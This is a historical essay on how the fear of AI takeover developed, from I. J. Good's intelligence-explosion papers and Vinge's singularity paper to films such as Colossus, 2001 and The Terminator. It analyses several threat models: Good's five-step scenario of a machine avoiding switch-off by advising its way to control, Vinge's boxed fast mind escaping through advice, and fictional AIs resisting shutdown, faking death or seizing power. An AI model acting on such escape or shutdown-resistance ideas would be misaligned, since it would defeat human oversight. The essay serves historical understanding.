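| Lecture of 1958 | A really useful artificial brain in roughly 13 to 30 years, if within a century at all | The period ended in about 1989 without one |
| Essay of 1962 | The explosion in 1978, "for what it is worth" | No explosion |
| Paper of 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine more probable than not before 2001 | No such machine |

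Good got the dates wrong every time, always in the same direction. He also underestimated how much people would spend. To value an ultraintelligent machine, he used as his unit an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. The machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million Keyneses. Simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost $100 billion. He doubted that anybody would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, without first seeing a working machine. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, largely for AI.

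On these figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify spending a millikeynes. This assumes the machine would be beneficial, but Good remarked that "the sign is uncertain", because humanity might become redundant. If the machine could be worth minus a megakeynes, the same arithmetic would justify spending as much on an equally small chance of preventing it.

Good predicted the design more accurately. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, to learn partly from rewards and punishments, and to handle ordinary language with ease. Apart from the miniature radio transmitters that he thought might connect the neurons, this is a fair outline of the systems behind today's chatbots. He also thought that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could probably build an ultraintelligent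 one at double the cost, which looks more doubtful. Developers of language models have usually found that doubling the computing used for training brings only a modest improvement, and their larger advances have come from much bigger increases in computing and from better methods.

### "So seldom outside of science fiction"

Right after the condition about keeping the machine under control, Good wrote, "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction." He added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

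This is unusually direct evidence of where the fear comes from. Most claims that fiction influenced AI researchers rest on resemblances between texts, but here the technical author most closely associated with the argument says where other people were making it. "This point" most naturally refers to control, which he had just mentioned, although it could refer to the whole argument about the last invention. Either way, a mathematician writing twenty years before *The Terminator* thought the point was familiar from science fiction and rare elsewhere.

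Good cited his own review, lecture and essay as sources for the explosion, so his remark is not an admission that he got the idea from stories. Nor does it mean that science fiction was full of the idea, which could have been uncommon in the genre as well as outside it. Ascher's survey of computer stories, published a few months before Good finished his first draft, found little about machines dominating people.

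Good's next paragraph has better evidence that he borrowed from a story. He recalled one in which a machine refused to design a better machine because "it did not wish to be put out of a job". He answered that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. He gave the same objection and nearly the same answer in his 1962 essay, without mentioning fiction. He may have met the objection in the story and then worked out an answer, or thought of it himself and noticed the story afterwards. Either way, he considered an objection found in science fiction worth answering.

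He returned to science fiction at the end of his discussion of what such machines would be worth. He wrote that people would fear and respect the machines, and perhaps even love them. Some readers might find this fanciful, but to him it seemed "very real and urgent" and worth emphasizing outside science fiction. He evidently wanted, in part, to move the subject from fiction into technical literature.

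Later writers often dropped the condition about control from Good's most famous sentence. Wikipedia, for instance, ends the quotation with a full stop after "need ever make", which makes a conditional claim unconditional. Vernor Vinge included the condition when he quoted Good in *Technological Singularity*, but complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences". That criticism is fair to the 1965 paper but less fair to Good himself, who had mentioned extermination in 1958.

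### From survival to extinction

The 1965 paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good gave little support for this claim, except that he expected the machine to give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. By the end of his life he seems to have believed nearly the opposite.

The evidence comes from *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of his paper, which he said he wrote "during the Cold War", and said he "now suspects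 that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote, "He thinks we are lemmings".

Barrat is not reliable about how Good came to the idea. He dates Good's work on the perceptron for IBM to 1960 and says the intelligence explosion was "born" with the talks Good gave two years later, but the printed lecture puts both in 1958. He also suggests that President Kennedy's assassination may have been on Good's mind, but Good had finished his first draft seven months before it. These mistakes affect Barrat's guesses about Good's motives, but they give little reason to doubt the biographical note, which he quotes directly and traces to a named person who knew Good well.

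The note is only a partial reversal. Good had always thought the explosion could turn out well or badly, and in 1998 he only "suspects" the worse outcome. His view of who had a choice changed most. In 1958 he thought the outcome depended on the aims people gave the machines, and in 1962 he could imagine the United Nations in charge of a single machine. By 1998 he thought competition between countries would leave nobody able to decide. He does not attribute this change to a book or a film in the note.

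### Do the improvements keep coming?

The usual objection to the intelligence explosion is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. An early version appeared alongside Good's 1962 essay, in a bracketed note by an associate editor of the book. He wrote that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a long time. His example, psychical research, is dated, but the general point remains relevant.

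Jeff Hawkins, who invented the Palm Pilot, put the objection in terms of computers. Wikipedia quotes him asking readers to imagine a computer that could design faster computers. He said it might speed up progress for a while, but computers can only get so big and fast, so people would "end up in the same place", only sooner.

A common reply is that a limit matters only if it is low. If machines level off far above human intelligence, people will hardly notice that the explosion was finite. Good considered a low limit in 1962 and thought it unlikely. He allowed that a very large brain might become unmanageable, as businesses and countries do. But he thought there were better explanations for why people aren't cleverer, such as that a much larger head would make a human top-heavy, which isn't a problem for machines.

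This reply addresses how high the limit is, but not how fast machines approach it. In the made-up example, suppose each generation is still 1.2 times as able as the last, but each new design also takes more work.

- If the work grows by 10% each time, the designs still arrive faster and faster, and the whole series takes twelve years instead of six.
- If it grows by 20%, the two effects cancel and every design takes a year.
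- If it grows by 30%, progress slows down, and the tenth design takes about two years.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky starts from Good's paragraph and calls the returns on this kind of reinvestment an open problem. Specialists are divided too. In a 2023 survey cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, 53% of machine learning researchers thought an explosion at least 50% likely. The survey defined an explosion as a feedback loop in which AI, by doing most of the research and development, makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The institute thinks this is far more likely if companies choose to automate AI research.

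## Computers that cannot be switched off: from the 1960s to The Terminator

The editorial that Ascher quoted in 1962 assured nervous readers that they could always pull out the plug, and Turing too had mentioned turning off the power. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, explained why this might not work. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes the passage, in which an ultraintelligent machine keeps itself running in five steps:

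1. It recommends who should operate it.
2. It recommends paying the operators well, and it selects older men who would not worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces these operators with robots, so nobody is left at the switch.
4. It has its opponents, the "neo-Luddites", ridiculed as "Ludditeniks".
5. If necessary, it has them imprisoned or executed.

The switch in Good's version works throughout. In the first two steps the machine only gives advice, which is sensible because most employers would like experienced, well-paid staff. Violence comes last, after the people who could have prevented it have retired. Wiener's machine owner could reach the switch but didn't know he should use it, whereas in Good's version someone may know this but no longer work there.

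Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of such machines, as they do with politicians. He did not explain in this passage why a machine would try to stay on. Almost any task would give it a reason, even without a fear of death, because it can't finish the task once somebody has turned it off. Asimov's Machines in *The Evitable Conflict* protect themselves for a similar reason, and their treatment of opponents anticipated Good's fourth step by twenty years.

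Good's argument depends on people doing what the machine recommends. A government could refuse to let a computer choose its own staff, but it would have to keep refusing, on this and many other questions, while the machine's advice kept turning out to be sound.

Good wanted somebody to start an association to consider the dangers and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. Yet he was oddly calm about the possibility that machines would replace people. If the machines were not conscious, he wrote, there would be "only a zombie world", which would be pointless. He gave that world a value of zero and thought it preferable to societies in which most people had lived in misery, because he considered their value negative.

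### Why a government would hand over its decisions

In 1966, a writer named Cade argued that governments would find it very hard to resist using machines with superhuman thinking ability. According to the extract in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Cade expected political leaders to realise slowly that such machines were possible. Building one would take a major national effort, and Cade argued that no country would go to that expense and then not use the machine for major decisions of national policy.

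The government would then face what Cade called an "awful dilemma". Restricting the machine's information would make its decisions worse, but restricting nothing would in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgement. Cade thought that a nation led by a superior and unemotional intelligence would quickly dominate the world, so other nations would also have to hand over control or submit to those that had. The process would end in "a single supreme central authority" over the whole Earth.

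In Butler's letter, people give machines more power because the machines are useful. Cade's governments do so because they fear other governments. Fear is a stronger pressure, because a country that dislikes giving machines power can't safely refuse to do it alone. But Cade overstated the case in saying that the prospect of domination was enough "to guarantee" that somebody would build the machine. Governments sometimes agree to give up weapons they would each like to have, as many did with biological weapons in 1972. The dilemma is also less stark than Cade made it, because a government could give the machine all the information it needed and still make the final decision itself, though this would help only as long as its ministers could judge the machine's advice.

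### One machine from two superpowers

In his 1962 essay, Good had a more cheerful idea about rival states. He thought it would be economical for intelligent machines to communicate and act as one. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a "summit conference", possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to join into a single machine. Good called this "a possible route to world government".

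Four years later the British novelist D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, in which the United States puts a computer called Colossus in charge of its entire defence. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, and together they blackmail humanity into obeying them. Hipple (2020) describes the 1970 film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, a study of AI in science fiction. Almost as soon as Charles Forbin's team switches Colossus on, it detects the Soviet system, Guardian, and makes contact. When officials cut the link, Colossus searches for other routes through the world's communications, and the two computers eventually announce that they are one. They detonate warheads in American and Russian silos and order executions.

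Jones's novel closely resembles Good's essay. In both, the superpowers build separate machines, the machines choose to unite, and the result is a world government. Jones could have read the essay, which Good had published earlier in Britain in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*. But Hipple cites no statement by Jones about his sources, and neither does *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which lists the novel and much of Good's work in the same timeline. A letter or interview in which Jones mentioned the essay would be much better evidence of influence than the similar plots and the order of publication.

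Both men could easily have reached the idea on their own, since they were writing in the years of summit meetings, communications satellites and the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Part of the idea was older than either text. In Fredric Brown's very short story *Answer* (1954), which Hipple reprints, engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one. They ask it whether there is a God, and it replies that now there is. In Harlan Ellison's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), American, Russian and Chinese war computers link up and kill everyone except five people, whom the combined machine keeps alive to torture. Three writers had the superpowers' computers join forces within five years, so the Cold War is a likelier common source than any one of them.

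The historian Stephen Mihm suggests a different link in the Taipei Times, writing that the name Colossus refers to "Alan Turing's wartime code-cracking computer". That would connect the novel with Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had both worked. But the engineer Tommy Flowers designed that machine, and the British government kept it secret until the 1970s. Jones was writing in the 1960s, so he is more likely to have chosen the name because it means something enormous.

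### Removing the switch on purpose

In Brown's story, a man leaps for the switch as soon as he hears the computer's answer. A bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. A computer that prevents people from turning it off therefore appeared in fiction at least sixteen years before Good's paper. In 1947, Jack Williamson's humanoids had already stopped their inventor from destroying the machine that controlled them.

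The makers of Colossus fortify it so that no enemy can sabotage it, which means that they can't get at it either. Stanley Kubrick had used similar reasoning in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a comedy about nuclear war. The Soviet Union's Doomsday Machine sets itself off if anybody attacks the country or tries to disarm the machine. Its builders deliberately gave it no off switch, because a threat that somebody can cancel is less frightening. Unlike Colossus, the device isn't intelligent, and its builders understand exactly what it does. The film's joke is that they built it as a deterrent but haven't yet told anybody that it exists.

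In its closing speech, Colossus says that "the object in constructing me was to prevent war", and that it has done so. This is literal obedience, since Forbin's team wanted peace but did not want a computer to rule them. Colossus also promises an end to famine and disease, and tells people that all they lose is "the emotion of pride".

Television stories were more optimistic. Hipple notes that Captain Kirk in *Star Trek* usually defeats tyrannical computers by talking to them until they destroy themselves. In *The Return of the Archons* (1967), a machine has ruled a planet for thousands of years, and Kirk convinces it that it is harming its own people. Three years later, however, Good expected the machine to win an argument with a human.

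### HAL and its advisers

*2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in April 1968. Its computer, HAL 9000, runs a spacecraft on the way to Jupiter. HAL predicts a fault in a piece of equipment, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong with it and go somewhere HAL can't hear them to discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them and three colleagues in hibernation, and refuses to let the other, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. Despite HAL's efforts to avoid being switched off, Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and shuts it down by pulling out its memory units while it pleads with him to stop.

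Two AI researchers are connected with the film. According to the BBC's *How 1984’s The Terminator predicted our AI fears*, Kubrick hired a consultant, Marvin Minsky, who had helped organise the 1956 summer school that launched AI as a field, and the name HAL came from Minsky. Accounts of Good's life often say that he advised Kubrick too, but this doesn't show which ideas he supplied, if any.

The novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film is better evidence. In it, two real researchers, "Minsky and Good", show in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains through a process like the development of a human brain. Clarke adds that nobody would ever know the precise details of any such brain, and that the details would be far too complex for a human to understand anyway. Good had described this kind of machine in his 1958 lecture, so in this case ideas about AI passed from technical writers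 to a storyteller in the 1960s.

In the film 2001: A Space Odyssey, Bowman tells an interviewer that HAL acts as if it has emotions, but that nobody can truthfully say whether they are real. The film never properly explains why HAL goes wrong. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL goes wrong because its duty to report accurately conflicts with its orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew.

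HAL appeared two years before Good's reply about the power supply, so the film may have prompted him to think about the problem. But the two machines' methods have little in common. HAL kills the crew, while Good's machine begins by improving people's pay.

### A program with no single plug

By the mid-1970s novelists were imagining programs that were not confined to one computer. John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) introduced what people now call a worm, a program that copies itself across a network. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), as *AI Risk & Opportunity* summarises it, such a program learns to break into new computers and spreads through them. It then works out how to improve its intelligence, and starts protecting itself and acquiring more computers. Finally it fakes its death so that it can grow in secret before turning on people.

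In the novel, unplugging one computer doesn't stop the program, because it survives on the others, and people who believe it is already dead have no reason to unplug anything. P-1 combines self-improvement with resistance to shutdown more fully than HAL or Colossus does. The timeline describes the plot in terms that Nick Bostrom introduced decades later, such as "treacherous turn". These terms may make the book sound more like a modern argument than it is, but the program does fake its death in order to gain strength.

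*WarGames* reached cinemas in June 1983. In the film, the American military has replaced the officers who launch its missiles with a computer, because too many of them refused to launch during a test. A teenager who thinks he is breaking into a games company challenges this computer to a game of "global thermonuclear war". As the American broadcaster KQED points out, nobody has told the defence network that this is only a game. The boy stops playing, but the computer continues because it is trying to win.

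In WarGames, a general demands that his staff unplug the machine. They tell him that the computers in the missile silos would treat the shutdown as a sign that an enemy had destroyed headquarters, and would launch. The danger of switching the machine off comes from how its designers connected it to the missiles, not from any resistance by the machine itself. The film ends happily. The computer plays noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner, then simulates every nuclear war it can generate and gives up. It is nearly the war-gaming machine that Wiener had worried about in 1960, except that it learns that nuclear war has no winner before it starts one.

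### What the 1984 film says

*The Terminator* opened on 26 October 1984. Most of it is a chase, and the BBC counts only two uses of the word "Skynet". Almost everything the audience learns about the computer comes from a short speech in a parked car by Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029. He describes a new, powerful defence network computer that was "hooked into everything" and "trusted to run it all". According to Reese, people say it "got smart". It then saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond".

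Reese later tells a police psychologist, in dialogue quoted in Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*, that the enemy is a computer defence system that a company called Cyberdyne Systems built for the American military. By 2029, he says, the human resistance had smashed its defence grid and won. As a last move, the computer sent a robot back to 1984 to kill the resistance leader's mother.

That is the film's whole account of AI. Reese doesn't say how the computer became intelligent or mention neural networks, although the BBC article calls Skynet a neural network. In his story, no one tries to switch the computer off, and it doesn't design a better version of itself. His knowledge is also second-hand, because he says in a draft script on the website Movie script stuff that he was born after the war, in the ruins. The draft describes Skynet as "a modified Series 4800", which makes it sound like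 an altered version of an ordinary product.

The robot is much harder to stop than the computer. Reese warns that it can't be bargained with and feels no pity, and it keeps crawling after its target even when half its body is gone. Sarah Connor destroys it by pushing the start button of a hydraulic press.

The computer's motive changed as James Cameron developed the film. In *Terminator*, a prose outline dated July 1982, an unnamed computer that controls the bombers and missiles decides to "have done with the folly that was Man" and to create real order and intelligence on the planet (Cameron, 1982). It acts out of contempt for humans, whom it considers obsolete, whereas in the finished film it acts because it sees them as a threat.

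### Where Cameron got it

Cameron has talked about his sources, so they are easier to trace than Jones's. In the British Film Institute interview *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, he recalled lying ill in a cheap hotel in Rome in 1981 and dreaming of a chrome skeleton coming out of a fire. He thought nuclear war "very possible, even likely", and felt that everyone around him was ignoring it. He said the robot owes as much to the relentless killers of late-1970s slasher films as to science fiction, and named Michael Myers from *Halloween*, Roy Batty from *Blade Runner* and the robot gunslinger from *Westworld*.

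All three are killers who pursue people on foot. Cameron did not name a story about a defence computer, or any scientist. He mentioned only the gunslinger from *Westworld*, not the staff's ignorance of how their robots work. The BBC adds that seeing *2001* as a child set him on the path to film-making. That film may also have influenced the robot's red eyes. Cameron was recalling all this about 35 years later, so he may have left something out, but his account suggests that Skynet was there mainly to explain where the robot came from. The nuclear war it starts reflects Cameron's fear about governments and missiles.

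Harlan Ellison complained that *The Terminator* had taken material from his television work, chiefly *Soldier*, a 1964 episode of *The Outer Limits* in which two enemies from a future war arrive in the present and one hunts the other. Cameron rejected the claim, but the companies behind the film settled with Ellison, and later copies carry an acknowledgement of his works. The settlement is poor evidence either way, because companies often pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The dispute also has little bearing on the fear of AI, because *Soldier* is about time-travelling soldiers. Ellison's story about war computers that become conscious and exterminate humanity is much closer to Skynet, but he did not base his complaint on it.

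### What the sequel added

The first of the six Terminator films came out in 1984, but the best-known account of Skynet comes from the second, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). In it, a reprogrammed Terminator explains that Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, when "human decisions are removed from strategic defence", and "begins to learn at a geometric rate". It becomes self-aware 25 days later. The people in charge panic and "try to pull the plug". Skynet launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counter-attack will destroy its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

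In Reese's account in *The Terminator*, the computer sees everyone as a threat, unprovoked, whereas in the sequel it is defending itself. The BBC interprets the first Skynet as overinterpreting its programming and the second as acting out of self-interest. The dialogue supports the BBC's reading of the sequel better than its reading of the first film, because Reese never says what Skynet's programming was. The story of a computer that learns, becomes self-aware and fights an attempt to shut it down comes from the sequel, though people may remember it as the plot of *The Terminator*.

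The sequel also touches on opacity, because Cyberdyne, the company behind Skynet's chip, is copying a device that nobody there designed. Its engineer Miles Dyson develops the chip from the wreckage of the first Terminator. According to Filmsite, he says that the salvaged processor didn't work but "gave us ideas".

| Film | Takeover | Too fast or too literal | Opacity | Self-improvement | Failure of the off switch |
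| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *2001* (1968) | Of one ship | Partly: HAL puts the mission above the crew | A hint, about HAL's feelings | No | HAL resists, but Bowman succeeds |
| *Colossus* (1970) | Yes | Yes: it prevents war by ruling | Partly: the two computers use a language nobody can follow | In the novel, at least | Yes: fortified, and armed with missiles |
| *WarGames* (1983) | No, though it controls the missiles | Yes: it plays the game to the end | No | No, though it learns | Yes: switching it off would start the war |
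| *The Terminator* (1984) | Yes | Yes: it decides in a microsecond | No | No | Nobody tries the switch |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Yes | Yes | Partly: engineers copy a chip from the future | Nearly: it learns ever faster | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. For instance, a stricter reader could leave *Terminator 2* out of the self-improvement column, because learning quickly is not the same as designing a better machine. But even on a generous reading, the 1984 film clearly contains only two of the five parts, takeover and excessive speed. Butler had stated the idea of takeover by 1863, and Wiener had stated the idea of excessive speed by 1960.

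### What the films originated

None of these films contains the first known statement of any of the five parts. The BBC credits Cameron with a "brilliant innovation" in combining the out-of-control computer with the killer robot. That is true of the film's best images but less true of the idea, which had precedents. Williamson's humanoids of 1947 took orders from a central machine, and in a 1962 essay Good expected robots whose "brains" would sit in the main machines and communicate with the robots' bodies. Mihm describes two novels from the late 1880s by Reginald Colebrooke Reade in which a locomotive becomes sentient and an all-knowing machine intelligence enlists every other machine against humanity. Cameron's contribution was probably the assassin who travels back in time to prevent an enemy's birth, a plot device that is not part of the fear of AI.

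*WarGames* comes closer to a new idea, because its missiles will launch if somebody turns the computer off, but even this resembles the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*.

The films in the table also left out the threat that Good described in 1970, a machine that stays on because it gives good advice and people gradually stop wanting to refuse it. Their computers hold on to power with locked doors, missiles and robots, and the people in them usually know that they are in a fight. *Colossus* comes closest to Good's threat. In its last speech, the computer predicts that people will come to defend it out of self-interest and that Forbin will learn to love it. Forbin answers, "Never!", and the film ends without showing whether the predictions come true.

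## What the 1990s added

Writers had stated all five parts of the fear in print by 1970, so none of them originated in the 1990s. The fear could still have begun in that decade in a weaker sense. If researchers had ignored the earlier warnings, people in the 1990s may have had to start again, and today's worry may descend more from them than from Wiener or Good.

### The technical literature after 1970

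Little technical work on AI risk appeared in the two decades after Good's 1970 paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* has entries for only three technical works between that paper and 1993, where its timeline stops, and mentions two more in cross-references. The true number was higher, because the timeline covers only works with a new idea and leaves out Weizenbaum's book. But nobody was building on anyone else's work in a sustained way.

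In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz repeated almost word for word Good's claim that human survival may depend on an ultraintelligent machine, but added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant. He doubted that a "merely intelligent man" could predict what it would do. Vernor Vinge later made this unpredictability one of his main themes.

Good returned to the subject in 1982 with a proposal about ethics. Designing an ethical machine seems to require a correct theory of ethics, and philosophers had failed to agree on one in 2,500 years. Good thought people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. But people would then have to trust the machine to answer honestly, and to act on its own answer, before they knew what an ethical machine was.

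The fullest warning of the period was a commentary on a work of fiction. Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) is about hackers who meet in a shared virtual world, and Marvin Minsky, Kubrick's adviser on *2001*, wrote an afterword to it. Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, dated the text 1 October, 25 days before *The Terminator* opened, though he later revised it considerably for the web. He expected programmers to stop writing detailed instructions and simply express their intentions to intelligent programs, which would write the code. He saw three risks in this:

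- People who leave the choice of means to a servant may discover too late that it misunderstood their goals.
- People tell themselves that they know what they want and just can't express it clearly. Minsky thought this was self-deception, because nobody has "pure and unmixed wishes" to express.
- People will be tempted to build programs that make themselves more and more powerful. It would then take only a slight accident of careless design for the programs to put their own goals first.

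The first risk comes from Wiener, and Minsky illustrated it with two of Wiener's tales, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. The second risk goes beyond Wiener's. The father in *The Monkey's Paw* knows what he wants, so more careful wording would have saved him. If Minsky is right, wording is only part of the problem, because people haven't decided what they want. He joked that a sensible first wish would be to ask the genie what one wants most.

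As examples of the third risk, he cited *With Folded Hands*, *Colossus*, HAL and the villain of *True Names*. He mentioned neither Wiener nor Good in this discussion. So a founder of the field, writing in 1984 about the danger of self-improving machines, took all his examples from fiction. That doesn't show he got the idea from fiction. He may have chosen these stories because readers of an afterword to a novella would know them.

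In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted that intelligent machines were dangerous but argued for building them anyway. He wrote that they "threaten our existence", and that even machines no smarter than people would have enormous advantages in competition with them. But he argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would sooner or later destroy a static culture. Larger disasters are rarer, so he thought a culture that grows fast enough to survive ever larger ones has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

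The mathematics of that last step is sound. If the risk of extinction stays at 1% per century, humanity will almost certainly die out eventually, but if it starts at 1% and halves each century, the total chance of extinction is only about 2%. Moravec's application of the mathematics is weak, because machines that threaten human existence are themselves one of the risks. They are also a much more urgent risk than the expansion of the sun, which leaves plenty of time to be careful.

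### Did the pioneers ignore the danger?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that AI's founders believed machines as intelligent as people were coming soon, but mostly failed to consider that more intelligent ones would follow. He said they "gave no lip service", let alone serious thought, to any safety concern, which he found astonishing even by the standards of the time.

MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* gives a different impression. It defends Bostrom's book against the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, but it lists Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky among those who had pointed to the risks. Both accounts can be right because they refer to different people. Turing died two years before the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, Wiener worked in cybernetics, and Good was a statistician. Only Minsky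 was a founder of AI research in Bostrom's sense, and his afterword came 28 years after the workshop.

Still, Bostrom's phrase "no lip service" is too strong. Arthur Samuel, who attended the Dartmouth workshop, discussed the danger at length in 1960, though only to dismiss it. Ray Solomonoff, another participant, published calculations in 1985 on how AI might speed up its own development. pedrochaves groups Solomonoff with Jack Schwartz, a critic of AI who nevertheless thought a new era of intelligent machines might overwhelm humanity. Bostrom's complaint seems fair for most of the others.

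A short forum discussion, *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*, suggests some reasons why AI pioneers might not have worried much. They may have privately known that powerful AI was a long way off, whatever they told the public, or the risks may be so counterintuitive that people needed another 60 years to understand them. One reply proposes that the share of AI writing devoted to risk has hardly changed and that there is now about a thousand times more writing on AI, though nobody in the discussion offers a count.

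The field's own troubles are a more likely explanation for the years after 1970. Bostrom describes how early programs that solved toy problems failed on larger ones, and how funding fell in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, until even academics avoided the name "AI". Researchers struggling to make their programs do anything useful had little reason to write about machines taking over, and could reasonably fear looking foolish if they did.

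### Vinge's paper for NASA

Vinge, who taught in the mathematics department at San Diego State University, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March of that year. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year prediction for three decades, so Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

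His argument runs as follows:

1. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades. If this continues, superhuman intelligence could arise in a computer, in a large network, or in people closely linked to machines. Biologists might also find a way to improve the human brain.
2. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. People adapt thousands of times faster, because they can try things out in their heads. Minds that do this at a much higher speed would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals.
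3. Such minds would create still more intelligent ones, in less and less time. Vinge quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion here.
4. Nobody can predict what happens after that, so Vinge called the event a singularity.
5. Nobody can prevent it either. Automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

He considered the first step uncertain. He wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, computer hardware might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and the singularity might never come.

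Fisher and Severini point out in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that Vinge had already called the singularity inevitable in a 1983 magazine column, but only added the argument from competition in 1993. They think his combination of accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion and competition set the pattern for later writers. Others had proposed all three ideas before him. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected progress to shoot up "to infinity" by 2025. Good had proposed the intelligence explosion, and Cade had argued in 1966 that competition would force governments to hand over power.

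### Why a locked room might not hold a faster mind

The paper's most original part is about confinement. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed in 1986 that people could keep superhuman machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, given some years of his own time, could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

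At that ratio, three years of the prisoner's thinking take about a minute and a half of the masters' time. If the masters sleep for eight hours, the prisoner has more than 900 years to plan the next conversation. The prisoner doesn't need to be wiser than they are. Good had suggested in 1970 that a machine could escape control by giving good advice, and Wiener had warned about speed in 1960. Vinge combined these ideas and applied them to a machine whose owners already distrust it.

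The argument is strong against masters who want to use whatever the machine tells them, but weaker against masters who restrict the questions. A machine that may only offer proofs of theorems, which people check line by line, has little chance to give advice. More thinking time also can't make up for missing information, because a prisoner who knows nothing about the lock won't learn how it works by thinking about it for a century. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years.

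He would probably have replied that a heavily restricted machine is less useful, so a less scrupulous competitor would win. He made this argument about built-in rules such as Asimov's Laws. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them. He gave no evidence for this, and it isn't obviously true of every rule. Brakes, for example, don't put a car at a disadvantage.

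Vinge addressed opacity only in a joke. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that they "were just tweaking some parameters". He was blunter about extinction than Good had been in 1965, calling it "one possibility" and suggesting that it might not be the worst. He thought superhuman minds might keep creatures much like people as components, the way we keep working animals.

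### The novelists and scientists he cited

Vinge's list of sources has 30 entries, nine of them novels or stories. Counting the first author of each entry once gives 26 people.

| Group | Authors |
| --- | --- |
| Fiction writers (7) | Poul Anderson, Greg Bear, Frank Herbert, Larry Niven, Charles Platt, Olaf Stapledon, Michael Swanwick |
| Scientists who also wrote the fiction cited (2) | Hannes Alfvén, Vinge himself |
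| Scientists, engineers and one philosopher (17) | John Barrow, A. G. Cairns-Smith, Michael Conrad, Eric Drexler, Freeman Dyson, I. J. Good, G. T. A. Kovacs, Lynn Margulis, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Roger Penrose, Steen Rasmussen, John Searle, Karl Sims, Gunther Stent, Kurt Thearling, Stanislaw Ulam |

Vinge cited more than twice as many scientists as novelists, but he cited most of the scientists on other matters, such as the computing power of neurons or the origin of life. To support his claim that recognition of the coming "cataclysm" spread from the 1960s to the 1980s, he cited Bear's story *Blood Music*, a story and a magazine column of his own, and a novel that the Nobel-winning physicist Alfvén wrote under a pseudonym. He suggested that science fiction writers had perhaps felt the effect first. He did not cite Wiener, Turing or any film.

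Vinge thought writers noticed first because those who write "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology will do. Once they assumed that machines would keep improving, they ran into "an opaque wall across the future", because they couldn't write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than themselves. By his own account, Vinge met this problem in the 1960s, when he proposed a story about a person with superhuman intelligence and the editor John W. Campbell told him that nobody could write it.

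Vinge's idea is hard to assign to either fiction or academia. He noticed a consequence because he was trying to write stories, but his premise was a measured trend in hardware. He stated the idea in whichever form suited him, including the 1983 column, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Tracing each step to its source is more useful, and Vinge names most of the sources. The idea of an intelligence explosion came from Good, the hardware estimates from Moravec, and some of the consequences from novels.

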